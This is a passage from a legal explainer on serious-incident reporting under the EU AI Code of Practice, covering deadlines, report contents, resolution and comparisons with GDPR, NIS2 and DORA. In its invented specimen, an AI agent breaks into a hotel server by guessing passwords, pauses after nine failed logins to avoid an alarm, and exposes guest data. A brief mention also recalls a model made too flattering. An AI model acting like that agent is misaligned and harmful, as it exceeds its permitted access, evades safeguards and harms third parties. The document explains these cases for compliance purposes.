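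A final version of the guidance could settle more questions, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026. The consultation closed in November 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, the European Commission's page still offered only the drafts. Finishing the guidance has since become less urgent because the EU has postponed the compliance deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* explains.

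### Calendar days and working days

The "days" in Measure 9.3 are most likely calendar days, because the Code uses "business days" elsewhere to exclude weekends. For example, a signatory has five business days to send the AI Office an updated Model Report, its account of a model's risks and safeguards.

Regulation 1182/71, the EU's general law on counting time limits, could change when a report is due. It leaves out the day of the event that starts a period, and it counts weekends and public holidays. But if the last day falls on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the period runs to the end of the next working day. Any period of two days or more must also include at least two working days.

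If a company becomes aware at 3 p.m. on a Friday that its model has helped to destroy a substation, the two-day window could end at any of these times:

| Method of counting | Report due |
| --- | --- |
| 48 hours from awareness | Sunday, 3 p.m. |
| Calendar days, leaving out Friday | End of Sunday |
| Regulation 1182/71 | End of Tuesday |

The regulation first moves the deadline from Sunday to Monday, because Sunday is not a working day. The period would then contain only one working day, so it extends to Tuesday. If Monday were a public holiday, the report would be due on Wednesday. The two-working-day minimum can extend only the two-day window. The longer windows already contain at least two working days in an ordinary week, so their deadlines move only when the last day falls on a weekend or holiday.

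The regulation probably does not apply directly, because it governs acts of the EU institutions and the Code is not one of them. A signatory could argue that the regulation applies by analogy, since the Code's recitals describe the chapter as part of, and complemented by, other EU laws. The signatory could add that the regulation would normally govern the matching two-day deadline in Article 73, and that a voluntary code should not be stricter than the Act.

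The AI Office could reply that the Code's purpose is to reduce systemic risk, and that a failing power network can keep causing harm over a weekend. Both arguments are reasonable. A company can meet the deadline under either one by reporting by Sunday. If it waits until Tuesday, it depends on a legal argument that no court appears to have considered for the Code.

The Code does not specify a time zone either. At 5 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco, it is 2 a.m. on Saturday in Brussels. If the AI Office's local date counts, the period starts a day later than it would by the company's local date.

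### Exceptional circumstances

The deadlines for initial reports apply "save in exceptional circumstances". The Code does not specify what counts as exceptional, who decides, whether the company must tell the AI Office it is relying on the exception, or when the late report is due. The phrase appears only in the sentence on initial reports, so it does not obviously extend the deadlines for intermediate and final reports.

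The Code also lets a signatory send a Model Report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim version without delay. Measure 9.3 sets no such conditions on its exception, which gives a company more freedom to invoke it but less assurance that the AI Office will accept it.

Uncertainty about the cause should not normally count as exceptional. Signatories report "to the best of their knowledge" and can state which facts are missing, so they can send an initial report before the investigation is finished. A cyberattack should not count as exceptional just because the security team is busy, since the five-day window exists for cyberattacks. Arnold and Llerena's argument that containment should come first would be stronger if the attack also disabled the company's communications or locked staff out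 of its records.

The exception might also apply if police asked a company to keep an incident secret while they pursued a suspect. Even then, the company could usually send the AI Office a brief confidential notice. The exception would excuse missing the fixed deadline, but the Act's duty to report without undue delay would still apply, so the company would have to report as soon as the obstacle had gone.

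## What the initial report must contain

Measure 9.2 of the Code lists nine kinds of information about a serious incident, and the initial report must cover the first seven. The other two, the root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, can wait for later reports. The first seven mostly concern what happened rather than why, which makes the short deadlines more workable. Signatories' reports are confidential, so outsiders can only estimate how much a company can find out by the deadline, mainly from where the evidence is usually kept.

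### Dates, harm and the chain of events

Point (1) covers the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximations. If the model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider should be able to find the time of a harmful output in its logs within two days. The harm may have started later, and only people outside the company may know when. The end date will often be missing at first because the incident is still going on. If model weights are stolen, there may never be a clear end date, since the thieves can keep using their copy.

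The list does not include the date of awareness, although every reporting window starts on that date. If an attack happened on 1 March and the report arrived on 20 March, the AI Office could not tell from the seven points whether the signatory had met its five-day deadline. A signatory that wants to show it reported on time has to add the date itself.

Point (2) covers the harm and "the victim or affected group". Two days after a model damages a power network, its provider probably knows which district has no electricity, but the network's operator would have to tell it which hospitals lost power and whether engineers can repair the equipment. Five days after a cyberattack, the victim may know which servers the attackers reached but not how many people's data they copied. A doctor can often diagnose an injury within fifteen days, but the provider may have no right to see the diagnosis. The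 words "affected group" help because the provider can describe the victims before anyone has identified or counted them.

Point (3), the chain of events that led to the incident, is harder to report because a provider often sees only its own part of the chain. Suppose a chemical company's AI agent, built on another firm's model, opens the wrong valve and contaminates a river. The provider may be able to see what the plant's software sent to the model and what the model returned. Only the chemical company knows whether the valve responded correctly and whether an operator ignored an alarm. The provider could describe the model's outputs within a few days. With 15 days, it could also compare its logs with the plant's, if the chemical company cooperates.

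Reconstructing the chain of events takes much longer when several automated systems react to one another. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", when trading systems reacted to one another and market value fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. US regulators took almost five months to publish their full findings. In a similar case, a provider could describe within 15 days what its own model did, but it would have to leave most of the chain unexplained.

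### The model and the evidence of its involvement

Point (4) is the model involved. A product name may not be enough, because the Code's glossary treats versions with different tools, safeguards or fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) as versions of the same model. A reference to "the model" means whichever version is relevant. A provider that runs the model itself can usually identify the version within two days. If the weights are public or stolen, other people can run the model on their own computers, and the provider has no logs to check. The provider might be unable to identify the version within 15 days, or at all.

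Point (5) is "a description of material available setting out the model's involvement". The company can describe the material without attaching it or finishing its analysis. On day two it could write that it holds 4,000 messages from one customer's account, that their timing matches the attack, and that staff have read 300 of them. This is much less work than a root cause analysis, which has to explain what led the model to produce the harmful outputs.

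More time to report does not help if the evidence no longer exists. Samwald and colleagues warn in the Code's recitals that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider becomes aware of an incident. The provider might have deleted old logs, or agreed with a business customer not to store the customer's prompts. It would then depend on someone else having a copy, and its report might contain little more on day 15 than on day 2.

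### The response and the advice to authorities

Point (6) covers what, "if anything", the company has done or intends to do in response. The company should find this point easiest, because it concerns its own actions. Within two days it can usually suspend an account, switch off a tool or withdraw a version of the model. A lasting correction may require new training and tests, so an early report can often only describe the plan for it.

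The words "if anything" suggest that a company may answer "nothing so far". Article 55 is somewhat stricter because it requires providers to report "possible corrective measures", which could include options they are still considering. A Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that the Commission also expects providers to be precise about proposed measures, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una*.

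Correcting a fault quickly can destroy evidence of its cause. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Code has no equivalent rule for models, but a signatory that replaces a faulty version on the first day would be wise to keep a working copy of it, because the AI Office may want to test whether the fault recurs.

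Under point (7), the company states what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do. This may be the most useful part of a report on an attack that is still spreading. A company that knows which software flaw its model exploited could recommend warning everyone who uses that software, and could ask the AI Office to alert other AI companies. Such advice can be useful within two days, since a company may know how to stop an attack long before it knows why the model took part. A company could also recommend actions that serve its own interests, but the authorities are free to ignore its recommendations.

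### Reporting before the facts are complete

The Code lets signatories report to the best of their knowledge, but they must record each gap in the report rather than leave a field empty. As act legal puts it, the duty is to report what is known, "not to know the unknowable immediately". The Code does not require signatories to explain why information is missing or say when they expect to have it, though both would help the AI Office decide how soon to ask again.

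Article 73 also allows an incomplete initial report on a high-risk system, but only when necessary to report on time. The Code does not set this condition, but it requires signatories to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents. A company therefore cannot keep reporting that the same information is missing without trying to find it.

The level of detail has to be "appropriate for the severity of the incident". This creates some tension with the deadlines, because a disruption of critical infrastructure may call for the most detail, yet the company has only two days to gather it. The rule on gaps lets the company manage this by sending a short account on day two and describing precisely what it still has to establish.

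Signatories may redact information only "to the extent necessary to comply with other Union law". The clearest case is personal data. A company can usually report that a chatbot's advice injured someone without naming the person, and EU data-protection law generally requires it to leave out personal details it does not need. Under this wording, a confidentiality clause in a contract or a law outside the EU would not be enough to justify a redaction.

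Trade secrets are probably not a good reason to redact an incident report either. Measure 10.2 expressly lets signatories remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish of their safety documents, but Measure 9.2 has no such exception for incident reports, and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. EU trade-secrets law permits disclosures that other EU law requires, though a company might still argue that it justifies a redaction.

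### The Commission's template

The Commission published a reporting template for serious incidents involving systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the template's fields as "in line with" the information required under Commitment 9. The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). Neither account mentions any field that goes beyond the Code. Measure 9.3 does not require signatories to use the template, so they could presumably report in another format that covered the same points.

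The template seems to have no field for the stage of a report. act legal observes that, given the staged duties, "one would expect" a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has boxes for the stage, including one for a combined initial and final report. It also has a field for the authority's reference number for the incident, which makes it easier to link a later report to the first.

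The missing field matters most for a long incident, because a company that reports every four weeks for six months will send at least six reports about the same event, and the AI Office has to know which is the latest. Signatories can solve this by writing the stage, the date of awareness and the relevant reporting window at the top of each report.

### A specimen report

The sample report below uses an invented incident, companies and model. A travel agency uses an agent built on a model called Halvorn 3, and the agent breaks into a hotel group's server. Halvorn, the model's provider, matches the attack to its own logs on 9 March, so its initial report is due by 14 March.

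| Item | Entry (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Heading | Initial report, sent 13 March. Aware of the model's involvement since 9 March. Five-day window: cybersecurity breach. |
| (1) Dates | Start: 3 March, 14:10. End: 6 March, according to the hotel group. |
| (2) Harm and victims | Guests' names and passport numbers were open to anyone on the internet. Affected group: guests of hotels in Denmark and Sweden. **Not yet known:** how many guests, and whether anyone downloaded the data. |
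| (3) Chain of events | The agency asked its agent to find out why bookings were not reaching the hotels. The agent guessed an administrator's password and copied the guest records to a web folder. **Not yet known:** who made the folder public. |
| (4) Model | Halvorn 3, January version, with web and command-line tools. |
| (5) Material available | Log of 212 commands from the agency's account. The times match the hotel group's server log. |
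| (6) Response | Suspended the agency's command-line access on 9 March. Kept the logs and a copy of the model version. Plans to finish testing a block on password guessing by 27 March. |
| (7) Recommendations | Warn other hotels that use the same booking software, because it allows unlimited password attempts. |

Halvorn doesn't explain why the agent guessed a password, because that belongs in the root cause analysis. It also leaves out guests' names, which the AI Office does not need at this stage.

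### Who receives the report

The report always goes to the AI Office. It also goes to national authorities "as applicable" under the Code and "as appropriate" under Article 55, but neither text specifies when they must receive it. Recital 115 of the Act names both the Commission and national authorities without that qualification.

The division of supervision suggests that if a company's own chatbot injures someone, a report to the AI Office should usually be enough, because the office supervises both the chatbot and its model. The same applies to AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, which the AI Office also oversees, according to Mondaq. If another firm's medical product built on the same model injures someone, the national authority for that product has an obvious interest in the incident too.

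The Code does not specify which country's authority should receive the report when an incident affects several countries. The draft form for high-risk systems uses the country where the incident occurred. In the specimen, that could be Denmark, Sweden or both, so a cautious company would send copies to both authorities.

### Confidentiality

The AI Office must handle the report under Article 78 of the Act, which requires authorities to store information securely and to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, among other things. Article 78 does not prevent the Commission and national authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, so a company can't assume that only the AI Office will learn what its report contains.

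Members of the public can request documents from the Commission under the EU's access-to-documents rules, but the Commission may refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation. In practice it has disclosed very little. When it confirmed in September 2026 that it had received a report from OpenAI, its spokesman would not say when the report arrived, according to EFE. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the report met any of the Code's deadlines.

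### What "not an admission of wrongdoing" protects

The Code's statement that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing" gives a company little protection in a civil claim. The statement is a recital in a voluntary code, and it records what the signatories "recognise". An injured person has not signed the Code, and courts do not have to follow it.

The facts in the report may also matter more than any admission. Suppose a man dies after following a chatbot's advice about a medicine, and his family sue the provider. If the provider confirmed in its initial report that the model recommended the dose, the family have strong evidence of what happened, even though it admitted no wrongdoing.

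The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It generally requires an injured person to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was at fault. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. Article 78 would probably not prevent such an order, because it restricts what authorities do with a report, not what a court can demand from the company. The company should still have the records, since Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

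Reporting does not create this liability, and a claimant could ask for the underlying logs anyway. But the report collects the facts in the company's own words, at a time when the company may still misunderstand them. A careful company that does not yet know whether an output caused an injury would write that the output "came before" the injury.

The statement is more useful in dealings with the AI Office. The Commission has endorsed the Code, so it could hardly treat a report alone as proof of an infringement. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that companies have an incentive to classify ambiguous events as less than serious, because filing a report looks like a concession, and that the recital removes the concession. This is only partly right, because the recital denies wrongdoing but leaves open whether the company has conceded that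 the incident was serious or that its model caused it. A company that reports as a precaution should state in the report that it accepts neither point.

The AI Office can also use the contents of a report against the company that sent it. If a report reveals that a safeguard failed as the company's own tests had predicted, the office could investigate whether the company had done enough to reduce the risk. German data-protection law offers stronger protection, because authorities need a company's consent to use its data-breach notification in proceedings to fine it. The Code contains no such rule. act legal compares the Code's non-admission statement to EU data-protection practice, where reporting does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold.

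A company that reports honestly still has some advantages in enforcement. The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made in codes of practice when it sets a fine, so a record of prompt reporting may help. Mistakes in an initial report also carry less risk than mistakes in later answers to the AI Office's formal requests, because the Act's fines for inaccurate information appear to concern those answers. A wrong estimate of the number of victims would probably do a company little harm if the initial report labelled it as an estimate, but repeating it as fact in reply to a formal request could lead to a fine.

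## Intermediate and final reports

The signatory fills the gaps in its initial report by submitting intermediate reports at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report covers all nine points of Measure 9.2.

### Updates every four weeks

In an intermediate report, the company updates the first seven points and adds further information "as available". That information includes the root cause analysis, so a company that finds the cause in week six can't wait until the final report to include it. If nothing has changed in four weeks, the company still has to send a report, though it could be very short.

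The maximum interval between reports is the same for every kind of harm. After a disruption of critical infrastructure, the company sends the AI Office an initial report within two days, but the next report may come up to four weeks later. The duty to report without undue delay still applies during that time. If a company learned a day after its initial report that the same fault threatened a second power network, it should tell the AI Office immediately.

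It is unclear whether an extra update restarts the four-week deadline. If a company files its initial report on 5 March and volunteers an update on 19 March, the next report could be due on 2 April or on 16 April. The later date seems more sensible, because it leaves no gap longer than four weeks and doesn't penalise the company for its extra update.

A company that resolves an incident within four weeks of its initial report doesn't have to send any intermediate reports. If it reports on day 5 and resolves the incident on day 20, its next report is due on day 80. The AI Office could therefore wait longer for an update on a quickly resolved incident than on an open one, even if the company is still looking for the cause of the resolved incident.

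### The root cause analysis

Point (8) is a root cause analysis. The company has to describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around. Halvorn, the invented company from the specimen report, might complete it like this:

| Part of the analysis | Halvorn's findings (invented) |
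| --- | --- |
| Outputs | Of the agent's 212 commands, 38 were guesses at the administrator's password and 3 copied the guest records to the web folder. |
| Inputs | The travel agency's request to find out why bookings were not reaching the hotels, and a "login refused" message from the hotel group's server. |
| Other factors | The agent could run commands without a person's approval. Its training rewarded finished tasks and may have taught it to treat a refused login as an obstacle. |
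| Failed safeguard | A filter checked the commands for malicious software but not for password guessing. |
| Circumvented safeguard | An alarm goes off after ten failed logins in a minute. The agent paused after every nine. |

Halvorn can get the outputs and inputs from its logs. The other factors are harder to establish, because the logs do not show what the model learned in training. Halvorn would have to rerun the saved version of the model, changing one condition at a time, to see when it stops guessing passwords. This may take more than 60 days.

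The Code does not list the other factors that a company should consider, but an appendix by Samwald and colleagues lists sources of systemic risk that could serve as a checklist. These include a model's capabilities, its tendencies (such as "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard to legal duties), its access to tools and the level of human oversight.

The safeguards in point (8) include the company's procedures as well as technical measures, because the glossary's definition of "systemic risk mitigations" includes governance. If a Halvorn employee had noticed the failed logins but had nobody to report them to, that would belong in the analysis too.

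Point (8) fits poorly when human hackers steal a model's weights, because no output of the model led to the theft. The provider could say so in its report and explain which security measures failed.

A final report can probably leave part of the cause unexplained, because signatories may record gaps in it as they do in an initial report. A company that had investigated properly could report that it still did not know why its model produced the harmful output. The duty to investigate has no end date, so the company would probably have to keep investigating after filing the report.

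### Patterns and near misses

Point (9) covers patterns from the company's monitoring that "can reasonably be assumed to be connected" to the incident, such as data on near misses. Halvorn might report that its agents had tried to guess passwords in 31 other sessions that month and that the target systems had locked them out each time. These figures would show the AI Office that the hotel attack was part of a pattern. They could also supplement the results of pre-release tests.

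The Code requires an incident report to mention a near miss only when a serious incident follows and the company sees a connection. If every target had blocked Halvorn's agents, Halvorn would have had nothing to report under Measure 9.3. The German wiki case was arguably close to this because, as EFE reported, some of the agents tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

This monitoring starts only at the model's release, so point (9) does not clearly cover warning signs from earlier tests. If Halvorn's testers had seen the model guess passwords before release, that finding would naturally go in the root cause analysis, as evidence that a safeguard was missing.

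### When an incident is resolved

When an incident is resolved, the four-week updates end and the 60-day period for the final report begins. The glossary treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has "adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate" the related systemic risks. This definition does not fully settle the date, because a company could associate at least four different dates with the end of an incident.

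In a hypothetical case, criminals use a model to break into a parcel company's network and scramble its delivery records. The model's provider learns of this on 1 March 2027 and blocks the criminals' accounts on 4 March. It shares the provider's logs with the parcel company to help repair the records. On 10 May, the provider finishes reassessing the model's cyber risks and switches on a new safeguard. The parcel company restores its last records on 21 June, and on 19 July the provider discovers that extra training had weakened the model's refusals.

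| Possible meaning of "resolved" | Date | Final report due | Fit with the glossary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The harm has stopped | 4 March | 3 May | Too early, because the provider has not yet assessed or reduced the remaining risk |
| The fix is in place | 10 May | 9 July | Closest, since the provider has also helped with repairs and reassessed the risk |
| The victims are restored | 21 June | 20 August | Not required, because the provider only has to adopt measures towards this |
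| The cause is known | 19 July | 17 September | Not required, though assessing the risk takes some understanding of the cause |

A company can sometimes stop the harm very quickly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it could rapidly roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide, and that it had done so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. If a faulty update caused a serious incident, a rollback might end the harm within hours, but the incident would remain unresolved until the company had also dealt with the related systemic risks.

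The words "if possible" matter most when nobody can undo the harm. Without them, an incident that killed someone could never count as resolved. They also matter after a theft of model weights, because the provider may never get the copies back. But they apply only to rectifying the harm, so the provider still has to assess and reduce the risk from the stolen copies, for example by warning the companies that the thieves could most easily attack with them.

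The deadlines are another reason not to make resolution depend on knowing the cause. Under the glossary's definition, the company can use the 60 days to continue its investigation after dealing with the immediate risk. If an incident stayed unresolved until the company knew its cause, the 60 days would mostly be time for writing up a finished investigation.

The word "adopted" is less clear. A company could claim that it adopted a safeguard on the day its managers approved it, even if engineers needed two more months to build it. Commitment 1 counts against this reading, because adopting a Safety and Security Framework there involves creating, implementing and updating it. A safeguard that hasn't been built also does nothing to serve the Code's purpose of reducing risk.

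The signatory makes the first judgement about whether it has met the definition, and the AI Office does not have to confirm that judgement. Only the signatory's own measures count, so if two companies' models contributed to the same attack, one could resolve the incident in May and the other in August.

Outsiders can't easily see how companies make this judgement. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for information on serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found none. No company appears to have published an intermediate or final report under the Code since then.

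### A worked calendar

If the fix on 10 May resolves the parcel company case, the provider's calendar looks like this:

| Date in 2027 | Event | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 1 March | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | The five-day window for a cybersecurity breach starts |
| Friday 5 March | The provider sends its initial report | Due by Saturday 6 March in calendar days |
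| Friday 2 April | First intermediate report due | Four weeks after the initial report |
| Friday 30 April | Second intermediate report due | Four weeks after the first |
| Monday 10 May | The provider resolves the incident | The updates end and the 60 days start |
| Friday 9 July | Final report due | 60 days after resolution |

The four weeks run from the date the provider actually sends its initial report, so reporting a day early makes both updates due a day earlier. The final report's deadline does not change because it depends only on the resolution date.

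Suppose the new safeguard fails its tests in May and the provider does not have a working one until 9 August. The provider owes three more intermediate reports, by 28 May, 25 June and 23 July. The deadline for its final report moves by 13 weeks, to 8 October, because the incident is resolved 13 weeks later.

### Incidents that stay open

The Code does not limit how long an incident can remain unresolved. If the provider in the example still had no working safeguard in March 2028, it would have sent about 13 intermediate reports and would not yet have a deadline for its final report.

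This gives a company some reason to leave an incident open, because the updates can be short, while the final report must include a root cause analysis that may be expensive and embarrassing. But with every update, the company also reminds the AI Office that it has not yet dealt with the risk. A company might therefore prefer to declare the incident resolved early, which ends the updates and gives it 60 days to submit the final report.

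The AI Office can challenge both choices. The company must report relevant information without undue delay whether or not the incident is resolved, and the office can send a formal request for information if the updates contain little. But the office would have to notice the problem itself, because the Code sets no deadline for the company to explain why an incident is still open.

The Code is also unclear about what happens if a fix fails after the final report. If the parcel company's attackers got around the new safeguard in September, the provider would probably have to treat the new attack as a separate incident with its own five-day reporting deadline. If the safeguard had never worked, the AI Office could argue that the provider had not resolved the first incident.

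### Similar incidents in one report

A signatory may group similar incidents that occur "within the reporting timelines" in its "report(s)" on the first one. The plural suggests that this rule covers intermediate and final reports as well as initial ones, so it could apply to incidents that occur months apart.

Suppose the provider learns on 6 April that the same criminals have used its model against a second parcel company. If the reporting timelines cover only the initial window, the provider has to submit a separate initial report by 11 April. If they last until the final report on the first attack, it could instead describe the second attack in its update of 30 April, 24 days after learning of it.

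The narrower reading is safer for the company and more useful to the AI Office, which would want to know quickly that the attacks were continuing. A company could send a short notice of each new attack within five days and combine the analysis in later reports, so it wouldn't have to write the same root cause analysis twice.

The Code does not define a similar incident, although its glossary defines a similar model. It also doesn't cover cases where the first incident is resolved before the second. The final report on the first would still be due within 60 days, because reports on grouped incidents must follow the first incident's timelines. The company would then have to keep reporting on the second separately.

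### Keeping the records

Under Measure 9.4, providers must keep records for at least five years from the date of the document or the date of the incident, whichever is later. In the worked calendar, the provider would keep its initial report until at least 5 March 2032 and a final report dated 9 July 2027 until at least 9 July 2032. The minimum retention periods for records of the same incident can therefore end on different dates.

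If an incident stayed open for more than five years, the provider could in theory delete its earliest records before writing the final report. The provider would be wise to keep all the records until five years after the final report, unless other EU law, such as data-protection law, requires earlier deletion.

### The link to the Model Report

A serious incident can also mean that a signatory has to update its Model Report. Measure 7.6 requires an update if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its explanation of why the model's risks are acceptable. The examples include a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, which could belong to a competitor.

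A serious incident doesn't always require the provider to update its Model Report. If the model made a kind of mistake that the provider had expected and planned for, the report's original explanation might still hold. Otherwise the provider has to repeat the full risk assessment, from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The updated Model Report can refer to the incident reports instead of repeating them.

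Samwald and colleagues set no fixed deadline for updating the Model Report, only "a reasonable amount of time" after the provider becomes aware of the grounds for an update. A provider could therefore send its final report on an incident before it has finished updating the Model Report. But if the fix itself changes the model enough to require an update, the provider has to finish that update before releasing the changed version. This could delay both the fix and the resolution of the incident.

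The AI Office can also use the Model Report to check a claim that an incident is resolved, because each update needs a dated changelog. If the provider declared the parcel company attack resolved on 10 May but its changelog showed that it had reassessed the model's cyber risks only in September, the AI Office could question whether the provider had met the definition in May.

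## How EU cybersecurity and data-protection law stages notification

The Code's sequence of a short first report, regular updates and a full final account resembles how EU law already handles cyberattacks and data leaks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers leaks of personal data, and the NIS2 Directive covers incidents at providers of important services such as energy, health care and cloud computing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial firms, and the Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of software and connected devices. All four laws require the first report sooner than the Code does, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

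Many of these reports go to a CSIRT, a national team that helps organisations respond to cyberattacks, or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Rules | Trigger | First report | Second report | Final report | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after awareness | Missing facts in phases, with no fixed dates | None | Data-protection authority |
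| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | One month after the second report | CSIRT or other national authority |
| DORA, Article 19 | Major IT incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the latest intermediate report | Financial supervisor |
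| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | CSIRT and ENISA |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | One month after the second report | CSIRT and ENISA |
| Code, Measure 9.3 | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days after awareness of the model's involvement | Every four weeks while unresolved | 60 days after resolution | AI Office, and national authorities as applicable |

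### Personal data breaches

Under the GDPR, the controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must notify the supervisory authority of a personal data breach. Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, gives the controller 72 hours to do so "where feasible". A controller that takes longer must include the reasons for the delay in its notification. The Code does not require such an explanation from companies that invoke exceptional circumstances.

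The notification describes the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the controller's response, and it names a contact person. *Notification of data breaches*, from Greece's data-protection authority (HDPA), also lists the cause. The controller doesn't have to know everything within 72 hours, because *Article 33* allows it to supply missing information "in phases without undue further delay".

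The GDPR sets no deadline for the last phase of a notification and requires no final report. A controller that identifies every affected person within a week can finish then, while another may still be sending information months later. The Code is stricter on this point because it requires updates every four weeks.

### Attacks on important services

ENISA summarises the NIS2 reporting trigger as an event that has caused or could cause severe operational disruption, financial loss or damage to other people or organisations. NIS2 therefore covers some events that the Code would treat as near misses. If an intruder gains control of a hospital's network and staff remove him before he switches anything off, the hospital may still have to report the intrusion.

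The first stage is an early warning within 24 hours. According to the *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, the organisation should say whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident is likely to affect other countries. Within 72 hours, it adds a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces that could help others detect the same attack.

The final report describes the incident in detail and gives its likely root cause and the measures taken. If the incident is still ongoing when the report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead. The final report is then due within one month after the organisation has dealt with the incident, according to the rule as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*. The Code also ties the final report to the incident's resolution, but NIS2 allows about half as much time.

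### Financial firms

DORA has the shortest deadline. Under Delegated Regulation 2025/301, one of its technical standards, a bank must report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the bank classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it still has four hours from the classification to report.

A separate standard defines an incident as "major" if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that could lead to data loss or passes at least two thresholds for factors such as the number of clients affected, outage length and cost. The first report covers the basic facts, including when the bank discovered the incident and which criteria the incident meets. The intermediate report adds the type of attack, the services affected and recovery progress, and the final report adds root causes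 and losses.

DORA addresses two matters that the Code leaves open. It separates awareness of an event from the judgement that the event is serious enough to report, and gives each its own time limit. It also lets many smaller firms report by noon on the next working day when a deadline falls on a weekend, though banks can't use this rule to delay their first two reports.

### Software and connected products

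The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act applies. ENISA opened the Single Reporting Platform, the online tool for these reports, the same day, according to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

Manufacturers have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. Freshfields explains that a vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. It is also severe if it has introduced, or could introduce, malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

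In the 24-hour warning, the manufacturer names the countries where it knows the product is available or, for an incident, states whether it suspects a malicious act. The 72-hour notification describes the problem and any steps users can take to protect themselves. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available, however long that takes. The final report on a severe incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification, whether or not there is a fix.

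### What an early warning is for

An early warning under NIS2 contains very little because its main purpose is to get help quickly. The CSIRT or national authority should reply within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, guidance on limiting the damage. The CSIRT can also warn other potential targets. If a water company reports an attack through its remote-access software on Monday, other water companies could disconnect the same software on Tuesday, before anyone knows who the attackers are.

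An organisation can send the warning before it is sure that the incident is reportable. Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, accepts a warning when the organisation cannot yet define the impact and the incident may turn out not to be significant. The preamble to NIS2 also asks member states to ensure that reporting does not divert staff from handling the incident. A warning of a few lines takes little time to write, which partly answers Arnold and Llerena's argument that fast reports hinder containment.

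The Code has no equivalent early-warning stage, and no official source appears to explain why. One likely reason is that the AI Office, which receives the reports, supervises companies and has no emergency team that could help a provider remove an intruder. Another is that Article 55 requires "relevant information" about an incident and possible corrective measures, which a one-line warning would hardly contain.

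A signatory could easily write such a warning, since by the time the Code's reporting period starts it could already name the model and the kind of harm in two sentences. The benefit would depend on whether the AI Office could act on the warning. If model weights were stolen, the office might alert national cybersecurity authorities and other AI companies. But when a chatbot has given one person a harmful answer, the provider can usually do more to prevent a repeat than anyone it might warn.

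### How the deadlines have worked

Most of the evidence comes from the GDPR, because its deadline has applied since May 2018. In its January 2026 survey, DLA Piper counted an average of 443 breach notifications a day across Europe over the preceding year, 22% more than the year before. Many concern small mistakes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 7,781 valid notifications in 2024, and about half involved letters or emails sent to the wrong person.

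These figures show that companies can report within days on a very large scale, but that a low threshold produces many reports that need no action from the regulator. The AI Office is unlikely to have this problem because it supervises only a few providers of systemic-risk models, and the Code covers much more serious harms than minor data breaches such as a misdirected letter.

Regulators have fined companies for late reports, though the sums are small for large companies:

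- **Twitter, EUR 450,000 (2020).** Its American parent company recognised a possible breach on 3 January 2019 but did not alert the Irish subsidiary that acted as controller until 7 January. The subsidiary notified the Irish regulator a day later. The regulator decided that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January, so the notification was late.
- **Booking.com, EUR 475,000 (announced in 2021).** Criminals tricked hotel staff in the United Arab Emirates into giving them access to the data of more than 4,000 guests. Booking.com learned of this on 13 January 2019 and told the Dutch regulator on 7 February, 22 days late.

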